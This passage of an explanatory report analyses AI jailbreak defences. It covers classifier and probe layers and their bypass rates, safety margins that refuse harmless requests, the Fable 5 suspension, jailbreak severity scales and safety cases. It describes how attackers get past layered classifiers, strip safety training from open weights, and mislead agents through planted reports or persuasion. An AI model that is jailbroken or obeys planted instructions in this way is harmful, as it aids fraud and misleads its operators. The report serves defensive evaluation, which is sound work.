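| Small classifier first, then a stronger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

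In the final design, the probe checks every conversation and passes about 5.5% of them to the stronger classifier. The system then combines the two scores. According to Anthropic, this adds about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. Testers spent over 1,700 hours on this design without finding a universal jailbreak.

The saving in computation is clear, but the evidence for greater security is weaker. If the final design had the same bypass rate as the old one, testers would expect 3.7 serious bypasses in 198,000 queries and would find one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer designs together had 8 serious bypasses in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate, which is firmer evidence that reading both sides helps.

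Anthropic also reports that refusals of harmless requests fell 87%, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05% with the final design. The final design's rate is about a third lower than the old design's rate in the table.

Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the bounty programme, using automated tools and considerable effort, found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence.

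### Monitoring after the fact

Some checks are too slow to run while a user waits, but a developer can run them afterwards. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes stronger classifiers that search past conversations for jailbreaks. The company also pays outsiders $1,500 to $26,000 for reporting universal jailbreaks and hires firms to look for them on forums and black markets. It can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days of learning about a weakness, although fixing a fundamental one may take months.

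This schedule suits the danger Anthropic had in mind, someone who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months to build a weapon. A fix after ten days would interrupt that work, but it would come too late to stop the fraudster who emptied the travel company's refund account in eight hours, or the false report that misled a headquarters for one night. Anthropic says its protection is weaker against attackers who need only a little help. An army that keeps its conversations on its own classified network would also have to do this monitoring itself.

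### The safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the boundary between allowed and blocked requests well inside harmless territory. Its classifiers therefore block some requests that are probably harmless. These requests form a safety margin, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still reaches nothing dangerous.

The library's assistant could protect the endings of novels in the same way by refusing to discuss the last three chapters. A reader who tricks it into describing the third-to-last chapter bypasses the rule without learning the ending. But readers with innocent questions about that chapter get no answer.

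Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests for Fable 5 into four groups:

- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a water supply through its computers;
- high-risk uses that security professionals also need, such as developing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software weakness;
- low-risk uses that mostly help defenders, such as finding weaknesses that other available models can already find;
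- benign uses, such as debugging or fixing a known weakness.

The classifiers are meant to stop everything in the first two groups. The margin consists of a large part of the low-risk group and some benign requests. Anthropic made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Within days of the launch in June 2026, researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software weaknesses and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that much weaker models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration, and concluded that the bypass had stayed within the margin. The US government had already restricted access to the model because of the researchers' report. Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

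A safety margin that blocks nearly harmless requests helps only against bypasses that unlock just those requests, and a universal jailbreak would unlock the prohibited uses as well. The developer also decides which requests count as nearly harmless, and therefore which bypasses count as minor, so an outside evaluator should check the actual output. Comparing that output with what weaker models can produce, as Anthropic did, is a good test that others can repeat.

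#### Who pays for the margin

Customers immediately complained that Anthropic's Fable 5 refused harmless questions, as Claburn (2026) reports in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. The article also includes Anthropic's statement that the safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Dianne Na Penn, a product head at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company knew it would block some benign requests at first.

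A rate per session can't be compared directly with a rate per request. If a session contains 50 requests and each has an independent 0.1% chance of triggering a classifier, about 4.9% of sessions will include at least one block.

The older model answers most blocked requests, which reduces the harm to users. Anthropic has also narrowed the margin where it could, and says that after a later update the biology classifier triggers on many fewer benign requests than it did at launch.

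### Why most flags are false alarms

Even an accurate classifier will mostly flag innocent people if attackers are rare. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It then catches 95 harmful requests and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so the share of flags that are correct is

95 / (95 + 10,000), or about 0.9%.

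The other rows of the table change one number at a time.

| Change | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| The classifier catches 99% of harmful requests | 99 | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| It wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless requests | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| The service receives 1,000 harmful requests | 950 | 10,000 | 8.7% |

Catching more attacks barely changes the last column, but reducing false alarms changes it a lot. These numbers also limit what an operator can reasonably do with a flag. Withholding one answer from each of 10,000 innocent users may be acceptable if it also stops 95 attempts to build a weapon, but closing all their accounts would not be. Having people review every flag for five minutes would take about 840 hours. A slower second classifier can handle most of these reviews. Cunningham and colleagues use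 one to keep refusals low even though their probe flags 5.5% of traffic.

A false-alarm rate that averages 0.1% can also be much higher for a few people. Suppose 1% of harmless requests are about chemistry and all the false alarms fall on those. Each chemistry question then has a 10% chance of being blocked, and a chemist who asks 20 has an 88% chance of having at least one blocked. Sharma and colleagues found that extra refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions than in general traffic. Bomb-disposal officers and security engineers face the same risk. Evaluators should therefore measure false alarms separately for the professions that will use the system.

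Developers can exempt some users from safeguards. Anthropic lets some organisations use models without the real-time classifiers after checking that they are legitimate, comply with its policies and have good information security. The exemption makes these organisations' access keys a new target, since anyone who steals one can use the model without the classifiers. Anthropic pays firms to look for such keys for sale.

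### When layers multiply protection

The miss rates of two classifiers multiply only if their errors are independent. If each misses 5% of attacks, two independent classifiers together miss 0.25%, but if the second misses 60% of the attacks that get past the first, together they miss 3%. An attacker makes this overlap worse by keeping only the prompts that pass the first classifier and searching among them for one that passes the second. The evaluator should therefore test the second classifier on attacks that got past the first, as well as on a general collection.

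Cunningham and colleagues found that combining the probe with a separate classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, and used less compute. The probe's scores also agreed less with a classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores agreed with each other. The probe reads the model's activations and the classifier reads the text, so a disguise that hides the text's meaning may still leave signs in the activations.

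Layers built from the same list of harms can still miss the same dangers. The researchers trained the probe and the classifiers on the same kind of examples, so a danger missing from the constitution could get past all of them. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, for example, are meant to block requests for help sabotaging a waterworks, but they aren't designed to catch a wrong dose chosen by the waterworks' own model. Anthropic lists fraud and scams as outside their scope, though other classifiers may cover some of that. A military summary that repeats a planted lie contains no forbidden content. Operators need their own checks for such failures, preferably ones that don't process language.

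### Open-weight models

Most of these layers run on the developer's computers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy without the classifiers, monitoring or account controls, and can try as many attacks on it as they like.

Refusal training stays in the weights, but further training can remove it. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes a study with FAR.AI in which researchers tampered with all 21 open-weight models they tested. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, warns that access to the weights lets people strip out safety features. Developers can't recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, whereas they can fix a closed model for every user at once.

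The loss matters more as these models improve. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) cites an estimate that open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. It also describes early research on safeguards that are harder to remove, including filtering out dangerous material so that the model has less to reveal. Filtering is the most promising approach for open weights because it doesn't depend on the model refusing. It can't help when a dangerous skill is also useful, as with finding software weaknesses.

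Open weights also have advantages for defenders. Outside researchers can study them freely, and an army or a bank can run the model on its own network and add its own classifiers and probes. These additions protect the operator's service from its users, but an attacker can download the same model without them and use that copy to practise attacks on the operator's version.

### Will the defences catch up?

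In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI argues that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack with existing defences, so the developers of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could fix theirs without a scientific breakthrough. This is convincing for the gap between those models and the most resistant ones. It is less convincing for future attacks, because FAR.AI built its tests from known techniques and so was unlikely to find a new kind of weakness.

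Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to keep finding ways round defences that used to work, as they usually have in computer security. Anthropic's own classifiers have followed this pattern. Contestants broke the 2025 version within a week, further testing exposed weaknesses in its design, and experts then broke one of its replacements.

The two views are compatible, since known defences can make the weakest models much safer while new attacks still succeed against the strongest. They differ over whether each round makes more work for the attacker, and the results so far are mixed. Testers took an average of 27 hours to find each of four universal jailbreaks for the old classifiers, and 100 hours to find the only one for the first replacement. The one serious bypass of the final design took 30 hours, but it wasn't universal, so it was less useful to the attacker.

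## Rating a jailbreak and deciding whether to deploy

Somebody will probably find a way past even the best safeguards, so developers and operators need to decide beforehand which findings justify taking a model offline. There were no agreed criteria in June 2026, when a narrow bypass led the US government to restrict Anthropic's two newest models and every customer lost access to them for more than two weeks. The industry has since proposed two scales for rating jailbreaks, but a rating alone doesn't show whether a particular system is safe enough to use.

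### What happens after somebody finds a jailbreak

Whoever finds a jailbreak should first repeat it, because a model may give a harmful answer once by chance. They should then tell the developer privately, since a public post would let others use the jailbreak before the developer can fix it. The developer tries the technique on other harmful requests to see how widely it works, and checks whether weaker models can produce the same output. After blocking the technique, the developer tests variations of it and checks that the model still answers harmless requests. An operator usually can't retrain the model, but it can remove a tool or lower a payment limit within minutes.

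Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks, although companies can usually fix the ones they know about. They want a disclosure system like the one cybersecurity built decades ago. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so he speaks for people who make such reports. After the June dispute, Anthropic opened a reporting programme for Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws to companies. Anthropic also said it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

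### The Fable 5 suspension

In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent a total of thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* reports that none of them found a universal jailbreak. The company did not claim to have prevented narrower ones. It aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and to catch successful attacks through monitoring. It kept customers' data for 30 days to support that monitoring.

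Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. The government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify software weaknesses and, in one case, to demonstrate an exploit.

Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed letter", which tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The order covered access to either model by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firm calls this use of export controls unprecedented.

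Anthropic couldn't reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. On 26 June the government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again. *Fable's Return and Fallout* quotes a letter in which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said weeks of negotiation had brought "significant progress". By then Anthropic was working on a classifier to block Amazon's technique. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

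#### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new and stayed within the safety margin. It said that all eight models it tested could reproduce the one exploit demonstration, and that several, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could also find the same weaknesses.

The company also objected to the precedent. Every safeguard in use has narrow bypasses, so in the company's view, a rule that recalled a model for having one would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic still supports giving the government power to block unsafe deployments. It wants a law to set out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts, and said the June order didn't follow such a process.

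#### The government's case

The government's own statements are short. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that a US official confirmed the order. RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026), an article on a conservative news site, relays an Axios interview with an unnamed official, who said another company's claim to have jailbroken Mythos had alarmed the administration. The official added that the administration had already pressed Anthropic to pause the release and that Anthropic had declined. Anthropic, however, says the bypass concerned Fable 5.

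Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's withdrawal of the order, which cites an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models. In export control, diversion means a product reaching someone who shouldn't have it. The word "now" suggests the department thought the risk had fallen since 12 June.

These statements don't explain why the department couldn't wait, but acting first was reasonably defensible. On 12 June officials may not have known whether Amazon's technique went beyond minor flaws. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, and Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards. If the technique had given attackers access to those abilities, they could have done damage that a later order couldn't undo, whereas Anthropic could restore a suspended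 model within days.

Suppose a three-day suspension costs $30 million and a broad jailbreak would cause $3 billion of damage in those three days. Suspending the model is then worthwhile if the chance that the jailbreak is broad exceeds 1%. A long suspension is harder to justify by the same calculation. Its cost keeps growing, and the chance that the jailbreak is broad falls if tests in the first few days show that weaker models can do everything the jailbroken one did.

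The order was also poorly matched to the risk. A jailbreak works for anyone who types it, but the order still allowed Americans to use both models. It kept the models from American attackers only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American.

The process drew criticism too. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and didn't need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports doubts about whether the law lets the government decide who may use an AI system. Rep. Liccardo's office wrote to Lutnick that his action raised important questions for the whole US AI industry (*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

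#### What rests on Anthropic's word

When Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined the order, the government had not published it, so the public knew its terms mainly from Anthropic. The public also depends on Anthropic for:

- the result of the pre-launch testing;
- the contents of Amazon's report;
- the comparison with weaker models;
- the claim that the government had given it only verbal evidence by 12 June;
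- the statement that researchers at CAISI considered both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to play the finding down. Its comparison with weaker models is the most important of these claims and the easiest for someone else to check, given Amazon's report. A fair check would give every model the same information, because the task is much easier for a model that has been told where the weakness is.

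FAR.AI's later search, described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, also found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Neither that search nor the pre-launch testing rules out narrow weaknesses like the one Amazon found. The US government had helped test the safeguards before launch, but it and Anthropic evidently had no shared rule for how to respond to a narrow bypass.

### Two scales for severity

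In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft of such a rule, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It runs from CJS-0, for findings that are only informational, through low, medium and high to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Raters score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- capability gain, or how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have;
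- breadth, or how many different targets and kinds of attack it works on;
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack;
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The sum of the scores sets a provisional level. Raters may raise this level, for example if the developer can't fix the weakness soon, but they may not lower it. A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0 whatever its other scores would have been.

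The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum invited comments until 21 December 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* adds that the Forum advised against relying on the framework in the meantime.

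The Forum also uses four scores, each from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope make up severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up likelihood. The scores add up to a final rating from low to critical, with capability gain setting a floor and a ceiling for the others. A zero means that the developer can deal with the jailbreak through its usual policies and ordinary security ratings, not that the jailbreak is harmless. Tom's Hardware finds the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, though it could not confirm that Anthropic was involved.

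#### One jailbreak on both scales

Suppose a tester at a bank discovers a jailbreak that, unchanged, makes a model both find serious software flaws and write malicious programs.

| Criterion | What the tester found | Anthropic's score | The Forum's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The model helps an expert attacker about as much as it would without safeguards | 4, the highest | 3 |
| Breadth or scope | The technique covers two unrelated kinds of attack | High | 3 |
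| Ease of use | A beginner can get a working attack on the first try | High | 3 |
| Ease of discovery | She needed months of specialist work and a large computing budget, and has told only the developer | 0 | 0 |

The Forum's scores add up to 9 out of 12, before any adjustment for the special role of capability gain. If someone posts the technique on a public website, its discovery score rises to 3 and the total to 12, the maximum. Anthropic's rating would rise for the same reason, to critical or close to it. The developer therefore has good reason to fix the weakness while only one tester knows about it.

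Suppose the technique works on just one program, but most of a country's banks use that program to send payments. The technique's score for scope drops to zero on both scales, and the Forum's total falls to 6, although the possible damage is enormous. Anthropic's draft allows for this by letting raters raise the level when a single output is dangerous enough, such as a new, critical flaw in widely used software.

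Software engineers already have experience with such ratings. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares Anthropic's proposal with three systems for assessing software flaws: CVSS, the usual severity scale; EPSS, which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw; and SSVC, which leads to a decision about what to do. Security teams use all three because a severe flaw in a program that nobody can reach may be less urgent than a moderate one that criminals are already exploiting.

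### Should capability gain come first?

Both scales put capability gain first, which keeps trivial findings from causing alarm. An attacker who tricks a model into flooding a website with traffic gains little, because criminals already sell that service. Amazon's finding took Anthropic's own product offline, but it would also score CJS-0 under Anthropic's proposed rule if the company's comparison with weaker models is right. The rule may still be a good one, but someone other than the developer should confirm the comparison.

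A bigger problem is that a jailbreak's rating depends on what other tools can do, which changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021 in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to discover Log4Shell at that time would have earned a high rating, on the assumption that no other tool could find it. Today the same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0, since every scanner detects the flaw.

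The lower rating makes sense for Log4Shell, because defenders have the scanners too. It makes less sense when the existing tool is a capable model that another developer released with weak safeguards, such as Grok 4.5. If raters treat whatever a jailbroken Grok 4.5 can do as already available, a serious jailbreak of a better-protected model may score close to zero. Each poorly protected release would then lower the rating of the next jailbreak, even as the public became less safe. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard avoids this by comparing each developer with the best protection achieved by others.

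Raters can limit the problem by recording the date and the tools they compared the model with. They can also rate absolute harm, without comparing it with anything. If a finding then rates high on absolute harm but low on capability gain, the developer can infer that blocking it on one model won't protect people and that the whole industry has a serious problem.

Capability gain is also a poor guide to how serious a jailbreak is when an agent already has permission to act. A fraudster who talks the travel company's agent into a £500 refund gains no knowledge or skill, but he does gain the use of the agent's access to the company's money. The same is true of someone who plants a false report in an army's files. Kumari reports Microsoft's advice to judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or an automated action, rather than by the technique. An agent's operator should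 therefore rate a jailbreak by what the agent could do before someone stopped it, and by how much of that could be undone.

### Making a safety case

Deciding whether to deploy requires an argument about the whole system. A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It includes a claim, the evidence for it and the conditions that would invalidate it.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) shows how a developer could make one about cyberattacks. The main claim is that the model has no abilities that pose an unacceptable cyber risk. The developer then works through four steps:

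1. Describe each way in which the model could help cause serious harm.
2. Choose test tasks that stand in for each of these.
3. Decide how to run the tests, including which tools the model gets.
4. Link the results to the claim they support.

Writing out a safety case exposes gaps in the evidence, such as a danger the developer has described but never tested. For Fable 5, thousands of hours of red teaming supported the claim that no universal jailbreak was easy to find. In a safety case, Anthropic would also have had to state what it would do about a narrow one, and an official who disagreed could have objected before the launch.

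Anthropic's ASL-3 report of May 2025 is an early example of much the same kind of argument. ASL-3 was the company's name for a stronger set of protections, which it introduced mainly to keep people from using its models to build weapons. The report can be set out as a safety case:

| Part of the case | In the ASL-3 report |
|---|---|
| Claim | Someone who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months to build a weapon is unlikely to get them |
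| Evidence | Classifiers block most attempts, searches of past conversations and paid reports reveal others, and Anthropic can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days |
| What would void it | A universal jailbreak that outlasts the attacker's project, a model so capable that a few answers are enough, or a stolen key to an account without classifiers |

The last row follows from the argument and is not a list from the report.

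Much of this has since changed. Anthropic has developed new classifiers, and in February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules under which it had introduced ASL-3. Version 3.0 focuses on Risk Reports and plans for future safety work. Semafor reported at the time that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, wants Anthropic to reverse part of the rewrite.

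Other companies have similar policies based on capability thresholds, as Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the companies' policies sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide. An operator can include all three in its own safety case by setting a tolerable failure rate, having an outsider check the evidence and naming the person who can switch the system off.

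### Two decisions

The following decisions concern invented systems. Both assume that attacks on the model will sometimes succeed.

#### A summary that leads to a strike

An army headquarters wants to approve strikes based on a one-page summary that a model writes each night from 400 reports. Its commanders will accept a 1% chance that, at least once in 100 nights, an attacker misleads the model and no officer notices. That works out to a chance of about 1 in 10,000 per night.

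In the tracker that iAfrica describes, the most resistant model gave in to hidden instructions 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. Suppose the headquarters uses a model this good, an opponent plants 15 new attacks every night, and the nights are independent. The chance that at least one attack succeeds in 100 nights is

1 − 0.977^100, or about 90%.

If officers catch 90% of the misleading summaries, the chance that one gets past them is about 21%. To meet the commanders' target, they would have to catch about 99.6%. By the rule of three, showing that rate would take about 690 planted errors in exercises, all of them caught, and officers have only ten minutes a night. The 2.3% also comes from attacks that give the model instructions, so it doesn't cover a news story that simply contains a lie.

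The commanders should refuse this use. They could still let the model sort the reports and point officers to the ones about the warehouse, as long as officers read those reports themselves and confirm the target with a source the model doesn't handle, such as drone footage.

Refusing to deploy the model also carries risk, because tired officers working without it may choose the wrong building. The headquarters should therefore run the same exercises with and without the model. If officers using it approve far fewer wrong targets, even when somebody is attacking the model, the commanders would have a reason to reconsider their refusal.

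#### An agent that pays refunds

The travel company wants its agent to pay small refunds without a clerk. It puts three limits in place:

- the payment system stops all automatic refunds once they reach £5,000 in a day;
- staff check the previous day's refunds each morning before the agent starts again;
- the manager switches the agent off for the rest of the month once confirmed fraud reaches £3,000.

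The agent can start work each day only if confirmed fraud that month is below £3,000, and it can lose at most £5,000 that day. As long as staff recognise fraud the next morning, the loss in any month stays below £8,000, however persuasive the fraudsters are.

If refunds average £50, the agent can pay 100 of them a day. Paying clerks £20 an hour to spend ten minutes on each would cost about £10,000 a month. Checking each of the agent's refunds for a minute the next morning costs about £1,000 a month, so the agent saves about £9,000 in a month without fraud. The company can afford an £8,000 loss, so it should deploy the agent with these limits.

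The weak point is the morning check. If staff missed every fraudulent refund, the company could lose £150,000 in a 30-day month. It should therefore plant some false claims before launch, continue afterwards, and switch the agent off if staff miss many.

Finding a new jailbreak wouldn't by itself change the decision, because the £8,000 limit is already based on the assumption that attacks succeed. An update to the payment software could change it, so after each update the company should keep the agent off until a test shows that the system blocks attempts to pay more than £5,000 in a day.
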